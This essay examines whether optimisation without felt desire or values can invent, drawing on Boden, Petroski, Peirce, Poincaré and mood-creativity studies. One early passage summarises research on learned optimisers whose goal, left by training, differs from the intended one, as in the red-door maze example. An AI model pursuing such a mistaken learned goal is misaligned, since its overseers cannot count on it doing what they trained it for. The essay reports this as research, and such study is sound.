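# Can optimisation without desire or values produce new ideas?

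## What do "optimisation", "desire" and "a new idea" mean here?

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores best by some measure, such as the shortest route, the strongest beam or the cheapest timetable. People usually describe an inventor as someone who is dissatisfied with how things are, imagines something better and works towards it. Whether optimisation could invent things without that dissatisfaction is an old question. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) traces scientists' interest in whether machines can create anything new back to the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything.

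Much of the disagreement depends on what "optimisation", "desire" and "a new idea" mean. An engineer who is annoyed by a bad antenna and wants a better one might spend weeks bending wire until she has it. A program might instead start from random wire shapes, calculate how well each would perform, keep the best, make altered copies of those, and repeat the process through thousands of shapes. It would also end with an antenna, and in 2006 NASA launched one produced this way, as Linden, Hornby and colleagues report. The engineer wanted a better antenna, but it is much less clear that the program wanted anything, or that its antenna is a new idea in the same sense as hers.

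### The parts of an optimisation procedure

An optimisation procedure has four parts: candidates to search among, variation that produces different candidates, an objective that makes one candidate better than another, and selection, which keeps the better candidates or builds on them. A person may write the objective, a system may learn it from data, or circumstances may fix it. Four cases show how much these parts can differ.

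| Case | Candidates | Variation | Objective | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Reproductive success in a given environment, written down nowhere | Some lineages leave more descendants |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Designs stored as data | Random changes and crosses between designs | A scoring function in the code | The program breeds from the high scorers |
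| Planner | Possible courses of action | Search through the alternatives | A description of the result to reach | The planner adopts the plan with the best predicted result |
| Language model trained by reward | Settings of the network, tried out through the answers they produce | Different answers to the same prompt | A score for each answer | Training shifts the settings towards answers that scored well |

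The cases also lie on a scale of how much of the goal the process itself represents. Natural selection is at the bottom because it represents nothing. Some organisms outbreed others, and biologists later describe the result as if fitness had been the aim.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Read literally, this strict definition excludes natural selection, although the paper later uses evolution as an example of an optimiser, with the caveat that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. The essay *The ground of optimization* uses a much looser definition, which covers any closed physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting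 points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances. Natural selection arguably meets this definition, but so, it seems, does a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. The four-part definition falls between the two. It includes natural selection, which has candidates and a way of sorting them, and excludes the marble, which has neither.

An evolutionary algorithm is one step up because its objective exists inside the system, as a formula that turns each design into a number. The system need not represent what the designs are for. A program that evolves antennas, for example, need not represent a satellite, a ground station or the reason for them to communicate. A planner goes further by holding a description of the outcome to bring about. It predicts the results of various actions and compares them with that description.

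It is hard to say whether a language model is an optimiser, because the finished model is easily confused with the process that trained it. A language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers often train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. That training is plainly optimisation, but whether the finished model is also an optimiser is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but does no searching itself, though it is the result of a designer's search. Most trained networks may be like the cap, but others might run a search of their own. Once training ends, the reward no longer steers the output of such a model, and its search is guided by whatever goal training left in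 it. If a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, it may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and nobody will know which until it meets a blue door.

So a reward-trained model might be classed with the planner or with a plant, which on this account isn't trying to achieve anything and only follows routines it has through selection. Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and that good results alone don't show that it is one.

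### Four things "wanting" can mean

The engineer's annoyance is a felt desire, meaning that there is something it is like to have it. On one philosophical account, the hedonic theory, every desire is felt, because to desire something is to tend to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that if this theory is right and artificial systems cannot be conscious, then they have no desires, however they behave.

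Most philosophers of mind require only a functional desire, which is an internal state that steers behaviour as a want does, whether or not anyone feels anything. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a definition that requires more internal structure, on which a desire is a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states.

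These definitions are fairly easy to meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model, each with a written backstory and a running record of what it has observed. One program's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked the replies into its plans. Without the party as a goal, it would be hard to explain what connected these conversations. On the functional view, this goal meets about every requirement one could set for a desire.

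There are two arguments for stopping at this functional notion of desire. It would be odd to say that someone who acts purely from duty, and takes no pleasure in it, wants nothing. And if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly learn what they wanted long before we settled whether they were conscious. The objection is that the functional notion is too broad. On some versions of it, even a thermometer has beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett replies that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a thing only where this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, and for a thermometer it doesn't. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though the line is blurry and an evolutionary algorithm falls close to it.

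If functional desire counts as desire, then a planner already has desires, and its inventions would be no evidence that invention is possible without them. People who say that invention needs longing or hope presumably mean felt desire.

Or they may mean values, which are the system's own standards for how things should be. Values can conflict with desires. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and still think that nobody ought to smoke. A being with values can also use them to judge its own task. Our engineer might learn what the satellite is for, decide that nobody should build it, and stop working, whereas the antenna program has no way to find its scoring function objectionable.

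The antenna program follows a criterion that people set. When NASA changed the spacecraft's orbit, Linden and colleagues rewrote the scoring function and narrowed the class of shapes to search, and the program evolved antennas to suit the new function just as it had for the old one. The criterion can also stay outside the machine. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that produces a dozen images at a time and lets Sims, or a visitor at an exhibition, pick the ones from which it will breed the next set. Sims wrote no scoring function because he did not know which visual qualities to favour. Having a written standard lets the antenna program run more independently but gives it no more of a stake in the result.

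### What counts as a new idea

The usual starting point is Boden's definition, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, of a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Ideas here include theories, jokes, recipes and steam engines, so an antenna counts as one. The value condition excludes things that are new but worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but would earn its author no praise. Some philosophers reject the condition because a method of torture can be ingenious without doing anyone any good. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. Other philosophers also require that an agent made the thing.

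"New" has two senses in Boden's account. An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea isn't historically new, because Shakespeare had it first. But it is psychologically new, so it is as interesting as Shakespeare's to anyone studying how minds produce ideas.

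There are also three ways of arriving at a new idea, each surprising in a different way. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Another is to explore an established style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and find something its rules already allowed. For example, English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, but few readers had seen a writer use as many as the seven Dickens used for Scrooge. The third and rarest way is to transform the space by changing one of its rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which meant benzene could not be a ring. August Kekulé's proposal that it was a ring solved a puzzle about benzene and opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

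Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something new possible, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. So two people could agree on every fact about a machine's design and still disagree about whether it transformed anything.

The weakest reading of "genuinely novel", applied to a machine's output, is that the output has never existed before. This is nearly worthless as a test, because almost any long string of random letters passes it. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 for a sentence that nobody had ever written. It gave her one about two unicorns dancing beneath a candy-floss sky, which was very probably unprecedented.

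A better reading of "new" is that the idea was not copied. Newton's calculus was original even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton didn't take it from him. For a machine, this means that the result was not already in what the system started from, which is the closest it can come to psychological novelty without our first settling whether it has a psychology. We can check this fairly easily for an evolutionary algorithm by looking at the starting population, but it is hard to check for a language model trained on a large share of the world's text. Ismayilzada and colleagues list memorisation among the possible explanations of outputs that look inventive.

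Another reading of "a new idea" is closest to patent law, which in the United States requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious. On this reading, the idea must be historically novel, valuable and modestly surprising, and combination or exploration can produce such an idea.

The most demanding reading counts only transformation as a new idea. Ismayilzada and colleagues summarise a similar ranking by Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In it, a chess strategy blended from existing ones is interpolation, a move unlike any existing move is extrapolation, and only something like inventing chess itself is invention. Whether a machine could reach that last level is a fair question, but it is less reasonable to require invention of every new idea, because most human work would fail. Boden estimates that the vast majority of historically new work by professional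 artists and scientists comes from exploring, and that even Mozart spent most of his time doing that.

Optimisation should count as producing something new if it produces an idea that is historically new, valuable and not copied. Whether it can produce transformation is a harder question, and a sceptic who accepts that optimisation can meet the first standard may still doubt this.

### Four claims that often travel together

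Boden lists the reasons people commonly give for denying that a computer could be creative. One of them is that the machine isn't conscious and has no desires, preferences or values, and so can't appreciate or judge what it is doing. That is one sentence, and it mixes felt experience with functional wanting, with the holding of standards, and with the question of who deserves admiration. Pulled apart, the case against the machine consists of at least four claims:

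- Emotion drives human invention. People invent because something frustrates them or because they hope for something better. This is a claim about human psychology, and observation and experiment can bear on it.
- Nothing new arises without emotion. This covers every process there is. One clear case of a new and valuable design from a process that feels nothing would refute it, and no number of passionate inventors could prove it.
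- Goals must come from a being with values. One can grant that a blind search finds excellent antennas and still hold that somebody had to care about antennas before there was anything to search for.
- Only a being with values earns the credit. This concerns what praise is for, and someone may hold it while accepting that machines turn out new things every day. Brainard takes a position of this general kind, although what she asks of a creator is agency and curiosity: she allows that current AI models produce novelty, and perhaps value, and denies that they are creative.

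The step from the claim about human psychology to the claim about every process is the easiest to take without noticing. Hunger may be why people cook, but it would be strange to conclude that only something with an appetite could produce a meal.

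## Why is human invention said to depend on hope and dissatisfaction?

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University who wrote histories of everyday objects, argued in *The Evolution of Useful Things* (1992) that dissatisfaction with existing artefacts is at the core of all invention. The book's publisher summarised his argument as "irritation, and not necessity, is the mother of invention".

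The paper clip is one of Petroski's examples. In the late nineteenth century people held papers together with straight pins, and dissatisfaction with them eventually led to the Gem clip, the bent loop of wire that is now standard. Many people have praised the Gem for its grace. *The Engineers Multifaceted World*, MIT Technology Review's review of one of Petroski's later books, recounts that he still found half a dozen faults in it, including that it holds only a few sheets, and pointed to the many patent filings for new variations. On this account a design never reaches a final form, because somebody can always find something wrong with it.

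"Dissatisfaction" is a loose word because it can refer to a fault in an object, someone's recognition of the fault, or their annoyance with the object. A paper clip can have a fault that nobody has noticed. A designer can notice the fault without minding it, perhaps because a patent on a better clip would be worth money. An office worker can be annoyed by a clip without knowing what is wrong with it. Petroski relies largely on objects, patents and company histories, which are good evidence that inventors look for faults but weaker evidence of how they felt when they found them.

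The graphic designer Paul Rand thought the thesis far too sweeping. In *Object Lessons* (1993), a review for The New Criterion, he called failure only one of many incentives to change, along with such things as order, chance, whim, faith and curiosity. The basic shape of the table knife was settled long ago, so a designer of a new one can change little except its looks. The George Washington Bridge has bare steel towers because the money ran out before anyone could clad them in masonry, not because of any failure of function. The Shakers, a celibate religious sect, invented the circular saw, the flat broom and the clothespin, and Rand attributed their work to faith and a wish for perfection.

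Petroski could answer some of these cases. A perfectionist is surely the most dissatisfied person of all, and a bridge that costs too much has a kind of shortcoming. But such answers stretch the thesis until it covers everything, because anyone who changes a thing on purpose presumably prefers the changed version, and so was "dissatisfied" with the old one in a very weak sense. The economist Herbert Simon defined design about as broadly, as changing existing situations into preferred ones. Rand saw this problem, and granted that he had nothing to disagree with if dissatisfaction need not involve a failure. So the thesis is either false, if dissatisfaction means annoyance at something that doesn't work, or close to true by definition, if it means only preferring a change.

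Rand's objection gives only limited support to the view that invention needs no feeling. Whim, faith and curiosity are also states of mind that people usually feel. Of the incentives he lists, chance is the clearest example of one that involves no feeling.

### The Post-it note

Chance played a large part in the invention of the Post-it note, one of Petroski's own examples. *Let Us Now Praise The Humble Post-it*, an essay adapted from the book, begins the story with Spencer Silver, a researcher at the American manufacturer 3M. Silver was trying to develop very strong and very tacky adhesives when he came upon one that held well but peeled off easily. It didn't help with the problem he was working on, but he thought it might have some commercial value and demonstrated it to colleagues. None of them could think of a use for it, and the formula went into the files.

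One of those colleagues was Art Fry, a chemical engineer who sang in a church choir. Fry marked the hymns for two Sunday services with scraps of paper, but some had often fallen out by the second service, and he was sometimes left without the words. He remembered the peculiar adhesive, and one Monday in about 1974 he came to work with the idea of a bookmark that would stick to a page and come off without damaging it.

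Fry's first attempts left adhesive on the paper, and he suspects that some pages of the hymnal are still stuck together. 3M let its engineers spend part of their time on projects they chose, so he could keep experimenting for nearly a year and a half. He didn't want the bookmarks to stick to one another, so he put adhesive at only one end, which also made the slips suitable as removable notes. The company's marketing staff were unenthusiastic because the notes would cost more than scratch paper, but Fry persuaded one division to test the market. Early results were poor, but office workers who received samples found many uses for them, and the notes were generally available by mid-1980.

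Silver's adhesive was new, but it may not have been the invention, because Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable, and for several years nobody could say what the adhesive was good for. It may have been valuable all along without anyone noticing, but in that case nobody could have recognised it as a creative idea when it first appeared.

Fry's idea has a better claim to be called an invention. It combined a bookmark with a glue, in Boden's sense of combination, and gave the glue a purpose. The work that followed matters too, since people eventually bought a notepad, which depended on a decision about where to put the adhesive. Still, it seems fair to say that Fry invented the sticky bookmark when he had the idea, and developed it into the note over the following year and a half.

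If that is where the invention happened, annoyance helped by narrowing the many possible uses of a weak glue to one, but it didn't produce the glue. The glue didn't resolve any complaint of Silver's, about bookmarks or anything else. His result wasn't pure accident either, because he was deliberately searching among adhesives and knew enough to find an odd one interesting.

The buyers also complicate the thesis, because they expressed no need for the product until they had it. Petroski answers that people may take centuries to perceive a failure. Albrecht Dürer's 1526 etching of Erasmus shows loose paper bookmarks, and they had been falling out of books for the four and a half centuries since. But if a fault can last that long without prompting anyone to fix it, the fault explains very little by itself. The difference in 1974 was that the man annoyed by it happened to know about the glue.

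The annoyance that prompts an invention need not be the inventor's own. Petroski tells how Richard Drew, a young 3M technician, was delivering sandpaper to a body shop in 1925 when he heard the workers cursing. Customers wanted cars in two colours, and the glue that held the masking paper often pulled off the first coat. Drew promised to solve the problem. He spent two years trying oils, resins and papers, while others suggested that he drop it, and succeeded with crepe paper left over from unrelated experiments. Later he developed transparent tape, which yellowed with age and tore diagonally off the roll. Users accepted these defects, but inventors such as Drew treated each one as a challenge, partly because they and their bosses knew that competitors would do the same.

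### Doubt, difficulty and beauty

Several philosophers and scientists had already given feeling a role in thought in general. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), described doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that we are content to stay in. He called the struggle from doubt to belief "inquiry", and held that the irritation of doubt is its only immediate motive. Writing down a question isn't enough to start an inquiry, in his view, because the doubt has to be real. He also held that inquiry ends when the doubt does, since a firm belief satisfies us whether or not it is true.

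A year later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce softened his account of the unease that starts inquiry. He imagined a passenger on a horse-drawn tram deciding whether to pay with a five-cent nickel or five copper coins. He admitted that it would be absurd to call this hesitation an irritation, but said it still prompts the small amount of thinking needed to make the choice. An unsettled choice that prompts thinking until it is settled is much closer to a functional desire than to a felt one. Peirce's account of how inquiry starts and stops would therefore hold even if nobody ever felt uneasy.

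John Dewey, who developed Peirce's ideas, divided thinking into five steps in *How We Think* (1910). The thinker feels a difficulty, works out what it is, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out what would follow from it, and checks by observation or experiment whether to accept it. In one of Dewey's examples, someone rinses tumblers in hot suds, stands them upside down on a plate, and sees bubbles form outside the rims and then move inside. The person guesses that the air trapped in the glasses first warmed and expanded, then cooled and shrank, and tests the guess with ice. The difficulty is only that the bubbles do something unexpected, and no one is unhappy with the tumblers. Dewey's starting point is therefore wider than Petroski's, because it includes surprise as well as annoyance.

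Dewey later placed the difficulty in the situation rather than in the thinker. In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938) he wrote that we are doubtful because the situation is doubtful, and he regarded doubt with no such basis as pathological. On this view, the feeling of doubt is at best a sign of trouble that exists whether or not anyone feels it, which leaves open whether something other than a feeling could serve as the sign.

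The mathematician Henri Poincaré was interested in a later stage, when a thinker has far too many ideas to examine. In *Science and Method* (1908) he described working for two weeks on what he later called Fuchsian functions. One night, after drinking black coffee, he couldn't sleep, and felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that a class of these functions existed. Later, while thinking of something else as he stepped onto an omnibus, he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

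Poincaré inferred that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, nearly all useless, and that only the few that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He compared the conscious inventor to an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination. Selecting by beauty works because, in mathematics, the useful combinations tend to be the beautiful ones.

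Poincaré's best evidence was that when a sudden inspiration turned out to be wrong, as occasionally happened, it would almost always have been elegant had it been true. This is what one would expect if he had unconsciously selected ideas for elegance rather than truth. But it is one man's report on his own mind, and he could not inspect the combinations he supposed his unconscious had rejected. In his theory, the feeling of beauty only selects which combinations reach conscious attention. It plays no part in making them, and a proof must then show whether they are correct.

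Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the strongest claim. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he argued that science could not do without intellectual passions. Scientists could establish endlessly many facts with perfect accuracy, such as the number of pebbles on a given beach, but almost none deserve their time. Passion helps them pick out the few that matter. It also keeps them working on a problem when they have only a hunch that an answer exists, and drives them to persuade others after the discovery. More recently, the cognitive scientist Hanne De Jaegher has similarly tied knowing to things mattering to the knower.

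Polanyi has a good point about the pebbles. Nobody can tell from a list of true statements alone which ones are worth finding out, so an inquirer needs some way to rank questions. It is less clear that the ranking has to come from a passion. Passions are unreliable guides to what is worth finding, as Polanyi knew. Johannes Kepler was at least as devoted to his false theory that the planets' orbits fit around the five regular solids as he was to the laws of planetary motion that made him famous.

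### Hope as a pair of beliefs

Dissatisfaction alone can't explain invention, because most dissatisfied people complain or get used to the problem without inventing anything. People also need to feel that an attempt is worthwhile, and in accounts of invention this feeling is attributed to hope.

In 1991 the American psychologist C. R. Snyder and his colleagues set out a theory in which hope consists of having a goal and two beliefs about it. "Agency" is the belief that one can get started and keep going. "Pathways" is the belief that one can find a route to the goal, or another route if the first is blocked. Snyder's questionnaire measures the two separately, with items on, for example, how energetically people pursue their goals and whether they can think of many ways out of a jam. Someone who is determined but has no idea what to try next does not have much hope in Snyder's sense, and neither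 does someone who sees several promising approaches but cannot face any of them.

In Snyder's theory, people feel good when they think they are making progress and bad when they think they are stuck, so feelings largely follow from beliefs. This makes it hard to cite the theory in support of the view that invention needs felt hope. If two beliefs and a goal are enough to keep someone working, the good feeling that often accompanies them might be a by-product. Snyder did think, however, that feelings influence later thinking about goals.

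In the stories from 3M, Drew carried on for two years after his promise in a body shop, and Fry carried on after his first bookmarks spoiled his hymnal. Both presumably had hope, in the sense that they believed a solution existed and that they could reach it. But the only evidence of this belief in the stories is that they kept working, so the belief can't also be used to explain why they did. A questionnaire avoids this circularity because people fill it in before anyone knows how they will behave, but Drew didn't complete one in 1925.

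### What Watson's memoir can show

*Scientific Experiments beyond Surprise and Beauty* notes that emotions seldom appear in scientific publications and textbooks, and that scientists often think poorly of emotions. Anyone who wants to know what researchers felt during a discovery therefore has to rely largely on interviews and memoirs. The paper also cites a 2019 qualitative study in which more senior scientists could name more roles for emotion in their work.

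In *The passionate scientist*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) argues that emotions are an essential part of scientific thinking. He rejects the assumption, which he traces to Plato, that emotion only gets in the way of reason. His case study is *The Double Helix* (1968), James Watson's account of how he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, which is unusually frank about feelings. Thagard argues that both positive and negative emotions contributed to finding hypotheses and to judging them.

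*Updating sentiment analysis of scientific narratives using AI emotions* used a language model to estimate the emotions in every sentence of the book, then averaged the estimates for each chapter. Joy was by far the most common emotion. Fear appeared early on, when Watson and Crick first worried that the American chemist Linus Pauling would find the structure before them, and rose considerably near the end. Sadness peaked around the middle, when relations with Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work was crucial, were at their worst.

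A memoir is a doubtful record of emotion, because a count of its emotional language measures how the author chose to tell the story. Watson wrote his memoir knowing that the story ended well. Joy was highest in the preface and the epilogue, where it made up nearly 70 per cent of the emotion. He wrote both after he had won a Nobel Prize, and the paper attributes the joy to hindsight. Maurice Wilkins, who shared the prize, published his own memoir fifty years after the discovery, and it scored lower on fear and sadness, perhaps because his memories of them had faded.

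Even if Watson remembered every feeling correctly, it wouldn't follow that the feelings helped. He and Crick once built a model of DNA and showed it to Franklin and her colleagues. Franklin objected, and it turned out that Watson had misremembered the water content of her samples. The correct model had to contain at least ten times more water than theirs. *Updating sentiment analysis* quotes Watson saying that he found this most annoying, but his annoyance came after Franklin had exposed the fault. Much of the negative feeling elsewhere in the book is aimed at Franklin, and it is hard to see how that helped to find the structure of DNA.

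Fear of Pauling is a more plausible contributor, since it gave Watson and Crick a reason to hurry. Watson writes that he stopped fearing a clash with the data once he and Crick had checked their final model against Franklin's measurements, which had reached them without her knowledge. His relief came from this check, which also justified his confidence in the model.

The memoir is decent evidence that discoverers have strong feelings while they work, and that these feelings rise and fall with the project's fortunes. It can't show what would have happened without those feelings. People who felt just as strongly and discovered nothing rarely write memoirs, although Watson and Crick were themselves in that position when they were hopeful enough about the model with too little water to show it to others. A single case can't establish that emotion is "essential", and finding out what emotion causes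 takes experiments that change people's moods and measure the effect.

### Five jobs for a feeling

The accounts disagree about which feeling matters, mostly because they describe different stages of the work. Petroski, for instance, writes about how a project begins, and Poincaré about what happens once there are many ideas. The work involves at least five separate jobs. The last column of the table describes each job without mentioning any feeling, to leave open what could do it.

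| Job | Feelings usually credited | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | Annoyance, doubt, surprise | A mismatch between what a thing does and what it should do, or what someone expected of it, leads to further work |
| Choosing a problem | Curiosity, intellectual passion | One question gets time and effort ahead of countless others |
| Filtering candidates | A sense of beauty | A few untested ideas go forward to a proper check, and the rest do not |
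| Sustaining effort | Hope, fear of a rival | Work continues through failures while success is still likely enough |
| Knowing when to stop | Satisfaction, relief, discouragement | Work ends when the result is good enough, or when more effort is no longer worthwhile |

One person doesn't have to do all five jobs. The painters noticed the fault that led to masking tape, and Drew sustained the effort. Franklin found the flaw in someone else's model. If a group can divide the jobs like this, a machine might take over one while people kept the others.

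A feeling that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. The hope that kept Drew going for two years would have looked like stubbornness if the crepe paper hadn't worked, and the colleagues who told him to give up may have been giving sensible advice. Peirce's satisfied inquirer may instead stop too early, with a false belief. So it isn't enough to show that inventors had feelings at every stage. We would also want to know whether the feelings came at the right time and in the right strength.

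In optimisation terms, these writers mostly give feeling a part in the objective and in selection, but hardly any in variation, which is the step that produces the candidates. Silver found his glue while searching for a different one, and Drew's crepe paper was a leftover. Poincaré thought that beauty is the basis for selecting among combinations the unconscious has already made. Snyder comes closest to an exception, since he describes hopeful people as expecting to find new routes to a goal, though they still have to find them.

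## Do emotions make people more inventive?

Music can change people's moods. In the *Happy creativity* experiment, participants took creativity tests either in silence or while listening to music that varied in how pleasant and how arousing it was. Happy music improved their divergent thinking, the ability to find many answers to an open question.

In the usual test of divergent thinking, people list unusual uses for a household object, such as a brick. *Creative thinking in Parkinson's disease* (Colautti, Magenes and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to score the list. Fluency is the number of suitable answers, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, originality is how rare they are among other people's answers, and elaboration is how much detail they contain. Someone who suggests a doorstop, a bookend and a paperweight might get three points for fluency but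 only one for flexibility, because all three hold something in place.

### Good moods and bad moods

*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) pooled 102 results from experiments and from studies that measured people's existing moods. People in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral one, but the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.15. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one in a good mood will score higher about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if mood made no difference.

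Bad moods made no reliable difference compared with neutral ones (−0.03). This counts somewhat against the view that dissatisfaction drives invention, although a bad mood isn't the same as dissatisfaction with a particular object. Good moods also had no reliable advantage over bad ones (0.04). This is odd, because good moods beat neutral ones by 0.15 and bad moods fell slightly short of neutral, so good moods should beat bad ones by nearly 0.2. The three comparisons probably come from different sets of studies, with different moods and tasks. If so, the average effect of a good mood depends a good deal on which studies are included.

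Baas and colleagues therefore sorted moods by pleasantness, by whether they are activating or calming, and by focus. A promotion focus is a concern with gaining something, and *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists* links it with ambition and hope. A prevention focus is a concern with avoiding loss or pain.

| Mood | Pleasant? | Activating? | Focus | Relation to creativity |
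|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Yes | Yes | Promotion | Strongest benefit |
| Relaxation | Yes | No | Prevention | Less benefit than happiness |
| Sadness | No | No | Promotion | None found |
| Fear and anxiety | No | Yes | Prevention | Lower creativity, especially flexibility |

Happiness and relaxation differ in two ways, so comparing them can't tell us whether people benefited from being energetic or from being focused on gains. Neither seems to be enough alone, since sadness also involves a focus on gains and fear is also energetic. The result for happiness mildly supports the idea that hope helps. But people can be happy and focused on gains without having a particular goal, whereas hope in Snyder's sense requires a goal and a belief that one can reach it.

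The table doesn't include the annoyance that Petroski wrote about, but it is presumably closest to anger, which is unpleasant and activating. The same three psychologists proposed a theory of such moods in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link* (2008), which reports four studies using tasks such as brainstorming and recognising objects in incomplete pictures. According to *The Link Between Creativity, Cognition, and Creative Drives and Underlying Neural Mechanisms*, a review of this research, they argued that activating moods, whether pleasant or unpleasant, lead to more ideas, and more original ones, than calming or gloomy moods do. Pleasant activating moods do this by making people more flexible, and unpleasant ones by making them more persistent.

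The theory that activating bad moods aid invention by making people more persistent would fit Richard Drew, who persisted with his masking tape for two years. It fits less well with the result for fear, which is activating and should have helped. The theory and the result are partly compatible, because fear harmed flexibility most, and the theory doesn't predict that bad moods improve flexibility. But if fear also made people more persistent, the gain was too small to make up for the loss. Annoyance might have a better effect than fear, but the averages for fear and sadness can't establish that.

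The tests also differ greatly from invention. The experimenter supplies the brick and the question, and participants may have only a few minutes to answer. They don't have to notice a problem, choose what to work on, or find out whether a suggested use works. An answer that is rare within the study counts as original even if thousands of people elsewhere have thought of it, so the tests don't require historical novelty in Boden's sense.

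The tests measure the production of candidate ideas reasonably well, but Petroski, Poincaré and Polanyi attributed almost none of that production to feeling. A small effect of mood on listing uses for a brick therefore does little to confirm or refute their accounts.

Feelings may matter more to whether people want to create than to how inventive they are. *Positive and negative affect facilitate creativity motivation* (He, 2023) reports two studies, one measuring the usual moods of 588 secondary school pupils in Hong Kong and the other inducing emotions in 653 undergraduates. In both groups, pleasant and unpleasant feelings went with a stronger motivation to create, as measured by a questionnaire, and pleasant feelings had the larger effect. So a bad mood might encourage someone to attempt something creative without improving the result, though people who report wanting to create may not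 go on to do it.

### Unhappy employees and good days at work

Workplace research gets closer to real invention, because employees face persistent problems and colleagues who may not like their ideas. *When job dissatisfaction leads to creativity* (Zhou and George, 2001) treated creativity as a form of "voice", in which unhappy employees try to change how things are done rather than leave or put up with them.

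In a sample of 149 employees, dissatisfaction went with the highest creativity only when employees felt that they needed to stay in the job and had at least one kind of help: useful feedback from coworkers, practical help and support from coworkers, or a sense that the organisation supported creativity. A dissatisfied person who can easily leave may do so, and one who gets no help may decide that it isn't worth trying to change anything.

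This is decent evidence that dissatisfaction can contribute to new ideas, though usually only in combination with something else. It also concerns dissatisfaction with a job, which can have little to do with the faults in a product. An engineer may resent her salary but have no complaint about the antenna she is working on. We also can't be sure that the dissatisfaction came first, since inventive people may become dissatisfied because their jobs leave no room for their ideas.

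*Affect and Creativity at Work* (Amabile, Barsade and colleagues, 2005) studied the daily diaries of 222 employees in seven companies and found that people were more creative when they felt better. The relationship was linear, with no sign of a point beyond which feeling better stopped helping. Good feeling also came before creative thought, by up to two days.

Because the good mood came before the idea, it is less likely to have been only the pleasure of having had the idea. The two could still share a cause. A project that is going well may cheer people up on Monday and lead them to an idea on Wednesday, and the idea might have come even if they had been in a bad mood.

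The two studies need not conflict. Job dissatisfaction is a lasting attitude, while the diaries recorded feelings that change from day to day, and someone who dislikes her job can still have a good day. Art Fry may similarly have felt both a lasting annoyance with his bookmarks and the good spirits to keep experimenting. If so, asking whether emotion helps is too crude, because annoyance might direct attention to a problem while cheerfulness helps with the search for an answer. Neither study directly tested whether the two feelings have these different effects.

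### When feeling stops guiding choice

Experiments on mood mostly replace one feeling with another. To learn whether people need feelings to invent, we would have to remove their feelings and see how inventive they remained. No ethical experiment could do this, but some brain injuries come closer to removing feelings than experiments on mood do.

Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review cases of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. Doctors compared the personality changes in an early group of patients to psychopathy, which involves shallow emotions and impulsiveness. These patients had terrible judgement, but standard tests found little or no loss of intellect.

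A later patient, E.V.R., had great trouble with everyday decisions. Goel and colleagues quote an account of his life after the damage. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did little except shave and wash his hair. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, driving to each one to see how busy it was. Before buying anything small, he considered brands, prices and payment methods at length. He would not throw away dead houseplants or broken fans.

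E.V.R. had many options and many reasons for each, but he struggled to weigh the reasons sensibly and then stop. He seems to have had trouble with at least two things that feeling is usually thought to help inventors do: choose what deserves attention and know when a result is good enough. An inventor with the same condition might think of fifty adhesives and never decide which to try.

Damage to this region doesn't simply abolish feeling, so we can't conclude that he had lost the feelings that settle such questions for other people. In an experiment reported in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, patients with this damage ate a particular food until they had had enough of it, then chose between actions that led to different foods. Healthy people stop working for food they no longer want. The patients kept choosing it, although they rated its pleasantness normally and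 had learned which action produced which food.

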